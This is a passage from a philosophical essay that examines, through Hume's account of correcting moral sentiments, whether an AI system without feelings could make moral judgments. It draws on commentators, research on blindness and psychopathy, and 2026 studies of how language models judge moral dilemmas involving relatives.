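The two readings are nearly equivalent for a human judge, but they can differ for a judge without feelings. A doctor who has never had hay fever can know that birch pollen causes it, although she would be wrong to say "Standing under that birch would make me sneeze." In the same way, an unfeeling system could believe that Brutus's character has the power to win approval from people who consider it impartially. But a belief that it would itself approve of Brutus if it were closer to him would be false, because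 being closer would not make it feel approval.

On the descriptive reading, therefore, the system can believe the verdict only if the verdict is about what people would feel. Hume's wording is ambiguous on this point. When he writes that "we know from reflection" what the distant crime would excite, he may mean that each of us knows this about ourselves, or that we know it about human beings in general. He had little reason to distinguish the two, because he thought human minds so alike that what would move one would move another. For a machine that understood people without resembling them, the two readings would differ, and we would have to choose between them.

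Both readings explain how the woman can call the Roman poisoner and her neighbour equally wicked. She doesn't have to feel equally strongly about them, because she is stating a fact about what feelings their crimes would cause. The readings are harder to reconcile with Hume's insistence that approval comes entirely from a moral taste.

### Cohon's problem and her solution

Cohon set out this trouble in 1997 as two difficulties. If taking up the common point of view means working out what we would feel if we occupied it, then a moral evaluation is an inductive, empirical belief about our feelings in an imaginary position. We form such beliefs by causal reasoning, the kind we use to predict that a dropped glass will break. Yet Hume says that we make moral evaluations by sentiment and not by reason, so his account of the correction seems to conflict with his own view of moral judgment.

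The other difficulty is explaining why anyone should prefer the common point of view to their own. Someone who wants to know the shape of a tower has a reason to walk up to it, because she will get a more accurate idea of it from there. Hume cannot give this reason in morals. He holds that passions represent nothing, so approval felt from the common point of view cannot represent a character better than approval felt from anywhere else. His own reason is that we would otherwise contradict one another, but Cohon finds it hard to see why we would. Even if such clashes feel contradictory, as Loeb suggests, that only gives people a motive to change their point of view, and does not make their resulting feeling more accurate.

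To resolve these difficulties, Cohon argues that whenever we reflect on someone's character from the common point of view, we actually feel approval or disapproval. This feeling may alter the one we had from our own position and merge with it. If it does not, we have two different feelings about the same character. For example, an employee whose manager promoted somebody else may feel a quiet approval of him when she thinks about how he treats everyone in the office, yet still resent him. Her resentment is the stubborn sentiment, but her praise of him still expresses a feeling she has.

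Cohon later explains that such a feeling can arise when sympathy with everyone a trait affects changes the observer's overall feeling. The changed feeling then either becomes approval or disapproval or causes it, though Hume does not say which.

Cohon answers the difficulty about preferring the common point of view by adding a belief. She argues that whenever we evaluate a character, we also make an objective causal judgment about the love, hatred, pride or humility that the character will produce. Such judgments can be true or false, and two people who make opposite ones contradict each other. Mistaken judgments can also cause serious practical problems. A man who relied on his own fondness for an old friend might take him into the family business, and find that the customers and staff could not bear him. On Cohon's reading, we take up the common point of view to make our causal judgments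 true and consistent and to avoid such problems.

The solution fits T 3.3.1.30 well, where Hume says that the interests visible from the common point of view produce the feeling on which moral distinctions depend. It fits T 3.3.1.18 less well, because if the woman already disapproved of the Roman poisoner as strongly as of her neighbour, Hume would not need to say that the Roman crime "wou'd" excite equal disapproval.

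The two passages can be reconciled if the feeling from the common point of view is real but weak. In the same paragraph, Hume admits that sympathy with those who deal with a person is "far from being as lively" as our feelings when our own interests or our friends' are at stake. The woman may then feel some disapproval of the Roman, and know by reflection how much stronger it would be if he lived in the next street. In the arithmetic about Brutus, the judge feels 5 and works out 90. The feeling makes the judgment a moral one, and the belief settles how good or bad the character is. This would preserve Hume's claim that approval is a sentiment, but it would leave the ranking of characters largely to reasoning that a system without feelings could do.

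On Cohon's solution, the system could make all the causal judgments. It could predict, perhaps better than we can, who will love or hate a person with a given trait. But it would not have evaluated anyone, because for Cohon the evaluation is the feeling that accompanies these predictions.

### A belief copied from the feeling

In Cohon's solution, the causal judgments are about a trait's effects. In her 2008 book *Hume's Morality*, she also allows for a belief about the virtue itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is among those who read Hume as distinguishing a passing feeling of approval, which is neither true nor false, from a moral belief, which is either true or false. Capaldi also separates the two, and he takes the belief to be a factual judgment about moral sentiments. A system without feelings could have such a belief.

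For Cohon, the moral belief is an idea copied from the feeling. It represents the trait as having whatever quality one experiences in approving or disapproving of it. Her reading takes seriously Hume's comparison of virtue and vice with colours, heat and cold. Someone who has seen a red door can believe, in the dark, that it is red. Similarly, a man who once admired a friend's courage can believe years later that the friend was brave and good, even when he feels nothing about it. Such copies would explain how people correct their language when their feelings are stubborn, because they could state a belief that did not depend on what they felt at the time.

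Chamberlain objects that a lively copy of an impression is, in Hume's system, a memory and not a belief. He also argues that the copy could not last, because anyone who remembers Rousseau's ingratitude will disapprove of it again, and the fresh disapproval will displace the copy. But that second argument works only if the thought of a trait always revives the feeling, and Hume's remarks about stubborn passions make that hard to accept for every case and every strength of feeling.

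In *Hume's Morality*, a review of Cohon's book, Swanton agrees with Cohon that people can copy moral impressions into ideas that are true or false, but thinks she presses the analogy with colour too far. Cohon holds that when people call a trait a virtue, they attribute to it a property, "whatever it may be", that they know by feeling. Swanton finds this too mysterious. She thinks that calling a trait a virtue means calling it a good trait of character, and that it is good because of further features, such as its usefulness. People who approve of a trait because they are wrong about its effects are therefore wrong about whether it is a virtue, even if everyone shares the mistake.

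The disagreement affects how much of a moral belief an unfeeling system could share. If Swanton is right, anyone who can trace a trait's consequences can grasp much of what makes it a virtue, although she too holds that people could not sense virtue without emotions such as benevolence. If Cohon is right, the content of the belief is a felt quality. A system that had never had the feeling would have no impression to copy, so it could state the verdict but not believe it, unless it could acquire the idea of virtue in some other way.

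Radcliffe (2006), in *Moral internalism and moral cognitivism*, argues that the details of Hume's philosophy of mind let him treat moral judgments as beliefs and still claim that morality moves people to act. Most readers had thought that he must choose between the two.

### Is there anything to correct?

All of these attempts to explain the correction assume that moral feelings vary with distance. Chamberlain denies this in his article on calm passions. He argues that, on Hume's own account of what causes moral feeling, the feeling is the same for every instance of a given kind of trait, wherever the instance occurs and however it affects the judge.

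His argument begins from the difference between detailed and general ideas. A detailed idea of a particular pleasure tends to cause a violent passion, but a person who thinks of a good only "under the general notion of pleasure" will want it calmly. Hume gives the example of the citizens of Athens, who voted on a proposal knowing only that it would benefit them greatly and that it was unjust. They rejected it, and Hume thinks they would have found it much harder to resist if they had known what the benefit was.

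Chamberlain applies this to character. If I think of my servant's kindness as a particular desire of his to help me, I will probably feel a lively affection that depends on how close we are. I can also think of it simply as a case of benevolence, and then general rules produce a calm approval. These rules are automatic associations, which also make us approve of virtue in rags. Since the approval responds only to the kind of trait, it is equally strong for a benevolent stranger in China. Hume allows that a calm and a violent passion can coexist even when they conflict, so the affection does not alter the approval.

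Chamberlain turns to the Enquiry to explain why we still call the servant and the stranger equally good when we love one of them so much more. At EPM 9.6 Hume says that a man who calls somebody his enemy or rival speaks "the language of self-love", while a man who calls somebody vicious or depraved expresses a sentiment that he expects all his hearers to share. On Chamberlain's reading, taking up the common point of view is just choosing moral words and so voicing only the calm, shared sentiment. It doesn't involve imagining oneself in another position or judging what one would feel.

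Reasoning still has a place before the feeling arises. Chamberlain imagines a colleague who refuses to spend money on social activities. I take him to be prudent, and approve. You then point out that he also shows very little interest in other people. If you persuade me that his trait is selfishness, I will disapprove without further reasoning. A system without feelings could follow the whole conversation, classify the trait correctly, and even use the word of blame that usually goes with selfishness. But without a calm sentiment to voice, its sentence would not express a moral judgment.

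This reading avoids Cohon's first difficulty, because the evaluation is a feeling throughout, but it is harder to reconcile with the Treatise. At T 3.3.1.18 Hume says that a crime in history would excite as strong "sentiments of disapprobation" as a recent one if it were in the same position, which implies that it excites weaker ones now. At T 3.3.1.21 he speaks of correcting "the different sentiments of virtue, which proceed from its different distances from ourselves". Chamberlain admits that both passages seem to count against him, but stresses that Hume makes each point only once. He also points out that when Hume compares the servant with Brutus, he mentions love, kindness, affection and admiration, none of which is strictly a moral sentiment.

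These two passages are not the only evidence against Chamberlain. Hume opens the paragraph about the servant by saying that "all sentiments of blame or praise are variable" according to our nearness to the person. Even if he is using "blame" and "praise" loosely there, for warmer passions, the paragraph before it, T 3.3.1.15, can't be read that way. Hume derives moral approval from certain sentiments of pleasure and disgust, and in the next sentence says that "those sentiments" must vary with distance. So in the Treatise he seems to hold that moral feelings vary, whatever his theory of general rules implies. Chamberlain is unsure what Hume intended in that book and rests his case on the Enquiry.

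In the Enquiry, Hume compares a statesman at home with an equally good one abroad and says that "judgment here corrects the inequalities of our internal emotions and perceptions" (EPM 5.41). A note nearby mentions lively sentiments of "love and approbation". Chamberlain answers that "lively" restricts the note to violent passions, and that Hume soon afterwards says people wrongly credit reason with decisions that come from calm passions (EPM 6.15). This reading is possible, but it requires setting aside the plain sense of both sentences. His account is more convincing as a statement of what Hume's principles imply than of what Hume says.

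This weakens his argument that moral beliefs are impossible, which works only if the feeling we have now and the feeling we believe we would have differ only in liveliness. Chamberlain allows that someone who imagines a bear in her garden can feel a slight fear and also believe that a real bear would frighten her much more, because a calm fear and a violent one are easy to tell apart. If distance weakens disapproval, the woman reading about Rome can likewise feel a slight disapproval of the poisoner and believe that she would disapprove much more strongly if he lived nearby.

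### What each reading allows a system without feelings

The table assumes a system that has ordinary factual beliefs and feels nothing.

| What a corrected judgment is | Can the system state the verdict? | Can it believe the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling, or the expression of one, as Flew, Blackburn, Snare and Bricke hold | No, it can only produce the words | No |
| The voicing of a calm sentiment that never varied, as Chamberlain holds | No, it can only produce the words | No, though it can believe that other people approve |
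| A description of what the speaker would feel | Yes, but the statement would be false | No, if it knows that it feels nothing |
| A description of what people would feel | Yes | Yes |
| A statement that a trait has the power to cause approval, as in Mackie's proposal | Yes | Yes |
| A factual belief about moral sentiments, distinct from the feeling, as Capaldi holds | Yes | Yes |
| A feeling from the common point of view, with causal judgments alongside it, as in Cohon's 1997 solution | Only the causal judgments | Only the causal judgments |
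| A belief copied from the feeling, as in Cohon's 2008 book | Yes | Only if it can get the idea of virtue without the feeling |

People also sometimes make moral judgments without feeling anything. A reader of Roman history may be too tired to feel anything about Brutus and still say, sincerely, that he was a better man than the servant. Hume's remark about correcting our language seems to allow for this, and if the judgment is a belief about what people would feel, as some readings hold, she and the system are doing the same thing. But she can also say what she herself would feel if she had known Brutus, and her own past approval of other people gives her evidence for it, while the system's evidence would all come from what other people have approved of.

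## Can something that has never felt sympathy learn what virtue is?

If Cohon is right that a moral belief copies a moral feeling, a system that has never felt approval has nothing to copy, so it could not believe that anyone is virtuous. Hume's general theory of ideas implies the same, and also that the system would not even understand what "virtue" means.

### The argument from the copy principle

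Hume never sets the argument out in one place, but its parts are all in his work:

1. Every simple idea first enters the mind as a copy of a simple impression that resembles it.
2. The idea of virtue is, or includes, a simple idea copied from the feeling of approval.
3. Something that has never felt sympathy has never felt approval.
4. Therefore, something that has never felt sympathy has no idea of virtue.

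Commentators call the first premise the copy principle. Hume presents it at T 1.1.1.7 as something he has observed, not as a definition. Whenever he examines a simple idea, he finds a matching impression, and the impression always comes first. To give a child the idea of orange, we show the child something orange. People born blind or deaf, he says, lack the ideas of colour or sound as well as the impressions. He challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a simple idea without a matching impression, so evidence about what blind people know could count against him.

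The principle covers only simple ideas. Hume can imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, although he has never seen one, because he has seen gold and rubies. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he says we can likewise conceive of a virtuous horse, because we know what a horse looks like and can conceive virtue "from our own feeling".

We could resist the second premise by treating virtue as a complex idea, such as the idea of a trait that makes people approve, but this definition still contains the idea of approval. Hume holds at T 2.1.2.1 that no "multitude of words" can define a passion, because passions are simple, and he would presumably say the same of approval. Words can only describe the circumstances in which a passion arises. A reader who has felt pride will recognise it from such a description, but one who has not will learn only when people feel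 proud and how they then behave.

Hume says at T 1.2.6.9 that if external objects are wholly unlike our perceptions, we can still form a "relative idea" of them without grasping what they are like in themselves. An unfeeling system might have a relative idea of approval, as whatever generosity causes in people that leads them to praise it. That idea would be enough for many true beliefs about virtue, but the system would not know what approval is like.

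The third premise follows from Hume's view that moral approval comes from sympathy. Hume also thinks that this approval is a distinctive pleasure, so even if a system could enjoy some things without sharing anyone else's enjoyment, those pleasures would not give it the idea of moral approval.

Hume also applies the copy principle to differences between people. He says a mild man can form no idea of deep-rooted revenge or cruelty, and a selfish person cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship and generosity. These people have felt some anger or affection, so they lack only the extremes. He adds that other beings may have senses we cannot conceive of. A system without feelings would be in a similar position regarding our moral sentiments.

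### The missing shade of blue

Hume's exception to the copy principle is the man who can imagine a shade of blue he has never seen. He does this while looking at all the other blues, arranged from deepest to lightest, which lets him notice where the step between neighbouring shades is too large.

The exception would help a person who had approved of courage and kindness but had never come across magnanimity. It does not directly help a system that has never felt anything, because the man works out the missing blue from the blues on either side, and the system has no related feelings to work from.

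Still, the example suggests that knowing something's place in an order can partly substitute for having an impression of it, and written language records a great deal of order. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments across Six Modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rate the similarity of colours, sounds, tastes and other stimuli from written descriptions. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades into orange, then yellow, and eventually back to red. A similar map of moral words would put "generous" close to "kind" and far from "cruel".

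Such a map leaves open what the feelings at each point are like. In *Why Utility pleases*, Hume imagines an absolutely malicious creature whose sentiments are the reverse of ours. His nearest human example is Timon, the Athenian man-hater, who embraced the young politician Alcibiades because he foresaw that Alcibiades would bring calamity on the city. The malicious creature must be able to recognise what benefits mankind in order to be pained by it. It could therefore sort characters into the same two groups as we do, while feeling pleasure where we feel uneasiness. The difference would appear in how it then acted.

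### Moral words without moral feeling

Hume has another argument that seems to exclude an unfeeling learner. He directs it against the theory that politicians invented virtue and vice to make people easier to govern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Bernard Mandeville. Hume replies that if people had no natural feelings of approval and blame, words such as "praise-worthy" and "odious" would be as unintelligible as "a language perfectly unknown to us" (T 3.3.1.11). He writes that politicians can stretch the natural sentiments, but "nature must furnish the materials" (T 3.2.2.25). He grants that education alone can sometimes make people approve of a particular action, but denies that it can produce the whole distinction between virtue and vice.

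This argument is about a society in which nobody approves of anything. Such a society may well be unable to develop a moral vocabulary. But a language model learns from people who do approve of things and whose words already have a meaning. A person without feelings who grew up among ordinary people would be in the same position. Hume would have to rely on the copy principle to show that neither could learn the words.

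### Inferring a verdict from facts

A paragraph in the Treatise (T 3.1.1.27) bears on how much an unfeeling judge could work out. Hume complains there that moral writers begin with statements about what is and then pass, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be. He says this new relation needs explaining, and that deducing it from entirely different relations seems inconceivable.

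In the twentieth century most readers took Hume to mean that no statement about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. If so, a system with only factual beliefs could never validly reach a moral verdict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other readings. On one, Hume rules out only demonstrative proof, the kind used in mathematics, which leaves room for probable arguments from experience. On another, he is explaining how people first discover virtue and vice. They cannot get these ideas by reasoning alone, and must respond to the facts with approval or disapproval. Once they have the ideas, they can infer from facts about how a trait affects observers' feelings that it is a virtue, as Hume often does himself.

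Suppose a woman has often approved of people who spare others embarrassment. She reads that people in another country pretend not to notice when a guest arrives late, and that guests are grateful for it. She can infer that this habit is a good quality before she feels anything about it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks people often judge this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a rule is moral because it forbids something people independently find upsetting, but that someone can apply the rule to a particular case without being upset at the time. Hume's friend Adam Smith also thought that people make most of their moral judgments by general rules drawn from their emotional responses to earlier cases.

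All these accounts require a feeling somewhere in the history of the judgment. The reading of Hume that allows later inferences assumes that the person making them has felt approval before. An unfeeling system would have to rely on feelings that people have had. Whether it can do so depends on whether people can share a concept the way they share information.

### Borrowing a concept from other people

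People can often talk and think about things they only partly understand. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because others in his community could tell the trees apart and he was willing to be guided by them. Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the Mental*, described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is mistaken, but his belief is still about arthritis even though he partly misunderstands the word.

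Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) extend this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. A model learns from text by people who wrote "elm" because of their dealings with elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough to connect the model's own use of the word with the trees. The same reasoning would connect its use of "generous" with generosity.

Borrowing a concept is different from reporting other people's opinions. When Putnam said there was an elm in the garden, he was making a claim about a tree, and he would have been wrong if the experts had been wrong about it. Chamberlain held that a system without feelings could know morality only as facts about what others approve of. If moral words work like "elm", the system could also call a person generous and mean it in the ordinary sense.

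Moral words may not work entirely like "elm". Botanists can explain what makes a tree an elm, and somebody who has never seen one can follow the explanation. If Hume is right about simple ideas, nobody can explain approval in the same way to someone who has never felt it. The experts would be people who feel approval from the general point of view, and the learner could only observe which traits they approve of. Deferring to them also wouldn't give the learner the feeling, so on the emotivist reading of Hume, the learner would be using the word without making a moral judgment.

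John McDowell (1981), in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, questioned whether an outsider could even learn which things a moral word applies to. Wit, patience and courage have little in common apart from the responses they draw from people. Someone who did not see the point of admiring them might memorise the examples but be unable to identify new ones. The question is partly empirical, and tests of language models on unfamiliar cases bear on it. A model that classified them correctly would show that it had learned the pattern from the examples, although it might still not share the concern that produced it.

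### Semler's argument that moral concepts need no consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an agent could have moral concepts without having any experiences. She does not claim that present AI systems have such concepts. On her account, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which she thinks may require demanding abilities. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. An agent with moral concepts must at least be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones.

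Semler's main example is pain. Each of us knows what pain is like from having felt it, but we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when we think about other people's. Somebody with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. She concedes that such a person would not have the whole concept of pain, but adds that nobody has the whole of any concept.

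Semler defends this view against Raffaele Rodogno, who thinks that only a being with moral emotions can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means. Rodogno compares a being without them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but he thinks she cannot grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or tired, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Semler answers that the woman can learn these connections, and how the brain produces them, without experiencing them. She might even infer some of them, for instance that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

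Semler also appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees red. Semler says they all assume she already had the concept of red. This overstates the agreement, because one well-known answer is that seeing red gives Mary a new concept of it. Hume would agree that she had been missing something, since she had never had an impression of red.

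The copy principle and Semler's argument can both be true, because Hume's "idea" is a faint copy of an experience and Semler's "concept" is an ability. A woman who has never tasted pineapple lacks the idea of its taste, but she can buy pineapples, cook with them and know who dislikes them. If having the idea of virtue means being able to call up a faint version of approval, Semler's agent lacks it, and Semler has not refuted Hume on that point. Her argument does show that a good deal of moral thinking could go on without the idea.

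Her suggestion, in a note, that such an agent could learn moral concepts from examples or explicit definitions raises more difficulty. Hume's remarks on the passions count against learning them from definitions. Learning from examples is more promising, and a language model has examples to learn from.

Semler also relies on the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences, and so would use moral words as we do. But a zombie has a process that does everything human sympathy does, apart from being felt. When it sees the surgeon's instruments, its state changes just as the onlooker's does, and its words and conduct follow from the change. A system trained on text need not contain any such process. So the zombie helps to show that using moral words does not require feeling sympathy, but it does not show that a system could use them without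 the underlying process.

### What people born blind know about colour

Hume says in his 1748 Enquiry that a blind man "can form no notion of colours". Psychologists have since tested what people blind from birth know about how things look.

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people born blind with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. The participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearances mainly by remembering what others told them. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from the kind of animal it is, for example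 that bats have fur because they are mammals.

Kim, Aheimer, Montané Manrara and Bedny (2021) later tested understanding of colour more directly in *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, since a banana's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

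These results support Semler against Rodogno. The blind participants understood well what colours do and why things have them, though they had never had an impression of colour. If that understanding counts as a notion of colour, Hume was wrong. He could answer that they had learned facts about colours but still had no idea of red, and brain scans give this answer some support. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) found that a region in the left temporal lobe supports knowledge of objects' colours in both blind and sighted people, while other regions do so only in sighted people. Sighted people therefore seem to store knowledge of colour in two forms, one of which does not depend on having seen anything.

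By analogy, a system trained on text might acquire the kind of moral knowledge that does not depend on feeling. The analogy is imperfect, because the blind participants could touch bananas and ride home in a friend's car, and they understood from their own lives what a warning sign is for. A language model has no such experience to reason from. But it was trained on far more descriptions than any person has heard, so it is likely to do well on the arbitrary facts that the blind participants tended to miss.

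How far the analogy holds also depends on whether Swanton or Cohon is right about virtue. On Swanton's view, what makes a trait good is like the purpose of a stop sign's colour, which a blind person can understand completely, while on Cohon's it is more like the look of red, which a blind person cannot fully understand.

### Psychopathy and the difference between morals and manners

Psychopathy is a closer comparison than blindness, which removes a sense but leaves sympathy intact. Psychologists use the term for a personality marked by shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, and often a history of harming others. In prisons they usually measure it with a 20-item checklist, which an assessor scores from an interview and the prisoner's records.

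Researchers have often tested whether people high in psychopathy can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In the standard test, the researchers describe a child who hits another child and a child who talks in class, and ask whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong and that talking would be fine.

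Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other men held in secure British hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Instead they treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the teacher said. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to show how well they had learned society's rules, in the hope of being released.

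This explanation leaves unclear whether the men could not draw the distinction or only chose not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nichols nevertheless counts the apparent failure of psychopaths on this test as important support for his view that feelings set moral rules apart from other rules. It also reports that Joshua May and Heidi Maibom instead attribute psychopaths' moral difficulties to faults in reasoning.

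Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, redesigned the test so that prisoners could not do well by condemning everything. They told the prisoners how many of the listed acts were morally wrong and asked them to decide which ones. Among 109 prisoners, the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

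Reviews of the wider research have found similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of studies that mostly used moral dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning. Psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.10 with poorer reasoning and about 0.16 with unusual decisions, which means that differences in psychopathy account for less than 3 per cent of the differences in people's decisions. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, reviewed research on people assessed with the checklist and found little support for the belief that they have no conscience.

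These studies suggest that people with weak sympathy can still sort wrongs much as others do. But they cannot refute the copy principle, because it requires only that a person has had the impression at some time, and the participants had probably felt some sympathy before. In *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*, Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than the other men's, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Hume doubted that anyone is wholly without moral feeling, and said that only disease or madness could remove it (T 3.1.2.8).

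This evidence fits Semler's distinction between working out what another person feels and feeling it too. She argues that an agent with only the first ability could still take account of every morally relevant fact, but admits that no such agent exists to test. A language model might be the first. Its score on Blair's questions would be weak evidence, though, because psychologists have published the stories and expected answers many times, and the model may have been trained on them. A better test would use new cases and ask why each act was wrong as well as whether it was, since Blair's psychopaths also differed from the other men in their reasons.

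## Do today's language models judge from the general point of view?

Hume's standard requires a verdict that stays the same when the judge's own position changes. A language model could distinguish every virtue from every vice and still fail to meet it, for instance by excusing a man's conduct because he is the one asking about it.

### What a Humean test would measure

An experimenter would test a person against this standard by keeping a case fixed and changing only the judge's relation to it. Suppose a woman hears that a builder has cheated a customer. She should reach the same verdict whether the builder is her cousin or a stranger, and whether he works in her own town or abroad. Her mood that day and any hope of hiring him cheaply shouldn't change the verdict either, though Hume expects her feelings to vary with all of these. In the arithmetic about the servant and Brutus, the test would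 show whether the judge's actual closeness to each of them still affects the final ranking.

Some changes look similar but alter the case itself. If the builder cheated his own mother, the relationship is between two people in the story, and it may make his conduct worse. Hume's judge considers a person as a friend, a master and a father, so such a fact can properly change the verdict. A model that ignored it would miss something relevant without being more impartial.

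A language model's own position is harder to identify, since it has no relatives or home town. But it always answers somebody, in some language, under instructions from a company, and it usually knows the case only from one person's description. Any of these could affect its verdicts as kinship and nearness affect ours. Several experiments from 2026 bear on this question, though some change the case and the judge's position at the same time.

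### Reporting a stranger and reporting a brother

The experiment in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) uses short scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. Each type of crime appears at four levels of severity. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones, and the frauds range from adding $20 to a travel claim to adding $20,000 to a department's travel budget. The wrongdoer is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member.

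For each scenario, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" With variations in the details, these questions made 1,296 prompts, which they gave to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

The models nearly always favoured reporting when asked what was right, and each model's median rate across the 16 combinations of severity and closeness was above 0.9. When asked what people do, they predicted reporting only about half the time on average. These predictions varied widely, rising with the severity of the crime and falling the closer the wrongdoer was to the witness. The models' answers about what they themselves would do resembled their verdicts about rightness much more than their predictions about people.

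The explanations differed in the same way. In one scenario, the witness's best friend breaks into a house and takes the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him would be right, because personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act. It answered no when asked whether people report in that situation, and cited loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend. Across the six models, words about loyalty became more common as the wrongdoer's relationship to the witness became closer, and the increase was greatest in the predictions of what people do.

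These results suggest that the models represent the partial and impartial responses separately, and that the wording of the question determines which appears. Similarly, a person can admit to loving a servant more than Brutus and still rank Brutus higher. However, the evidence comes only from the models' answers, so it does not show how a network stores the two responses. Human writing would supply both, since it includes novels about people who shield their brothers and codes of conduct that forbid doing so.

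The researchers regard the gap as a fault. They think the models apply rigid rules without using the social understanding shown in their predictions, so their advice may seem detached from how people live. They also say that a policy of giving loyalty so little weight may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective", because people in parts of East and South Asia often hold that a person's duties depend on role and relationship.

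A follower of Hume could describe the same gap as a successful correction, because the models correctly predict how closeness affects people but leave most of that effect out of their own verdicts.

But in these scenarios the witness, not the judge, is attached to the wrongdoer, and Hume does not ask the judge to ignore that attachment. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he observes that a man naturally loves his children better than his nephews, and his nephews better than strangers, and he bases our ordinary ideas of duty on this order of affection (T 3.2.1.18). A man who reports his brother for a false claim of $20 may seem treacherous to his whole family, and a judge who sympathises with them may agree. If the brother had instead broken someone's bones in a beating, the victim's suffering would matter far more. On this reading, the witness's closeness to the wrongdoer should affect the verdict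 on small wrongs but have little effect on grave ones.

The models judged reporting to be right slightly less often when the relationship to the wrongdoer was closer, and more often when the crime was more severe, as this reading requires. But they judged it right almost every time, so the experiment cannot easily distinguish a model that weighs everyone's interests from one that has learned to recommend reporting crimes. Minor wrongs by close relatives would be the most informative cases, because a Humean judge would be most likely to depart from a strict reporting rule there.

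Asking what the model itself would do is closer to Hume's test, because it puts the model in the witness's place and gives it an imaginary brother. The brother made little difference to the model's answers. But the model has nothing to lose by answering as it does, and people too can sincerely promise to report a brother and then not do it. The answers may also reflect what developers reward. When the researchers compared four versions of the open model OLMo, the gap between what the model judged right and what it predicted people would do varied with the model's size and with the second stage of its training.

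### When the reader's own family is in danger

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as the rule against killing. Their work, which appeared in March 2026, introduced a collection called Contextual MoralChoice. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas of this kind and wrote up to three variants of each:

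- a consequentialist variant, which states the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing a greater loss of life;
- an emotional variant, which describes the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams;
- a relational variant, which replaces strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages become "your family".

The study tested 22 models, giving each model every version of a dilemma 60 times and varying the form of the question and the order of the options to average out the effects of wording. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them chose to break it more often in the variants, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. For example, a model that chose to kill the gang leader 20 times in 100 might do so 30 times in 100 when the hostages were the reader's family. The models that kept most firmly to the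 rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The relational variants increased people's preference for breaking the rule by 12.2 percentage points, the emotional ones by 10.5 and the consequentialist ones by 8.3. Most models instead moved furthest when the text stated the consequences, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationship. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the originals, yet its shifts in the emotional variants followed people's fairly closely.

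The relational variant changes both the case and the judge's loyalties. The case changes because someone whose family is in danger may have duties that a passing stranger lacks, and the loyalties change because the text addresses the reader as the agent. An experimenter could separate the two changes by adding a version in which another man has to save his own family. If a model gave different verdicts for "his family" and "your family", only the judge's position could explain the difference.

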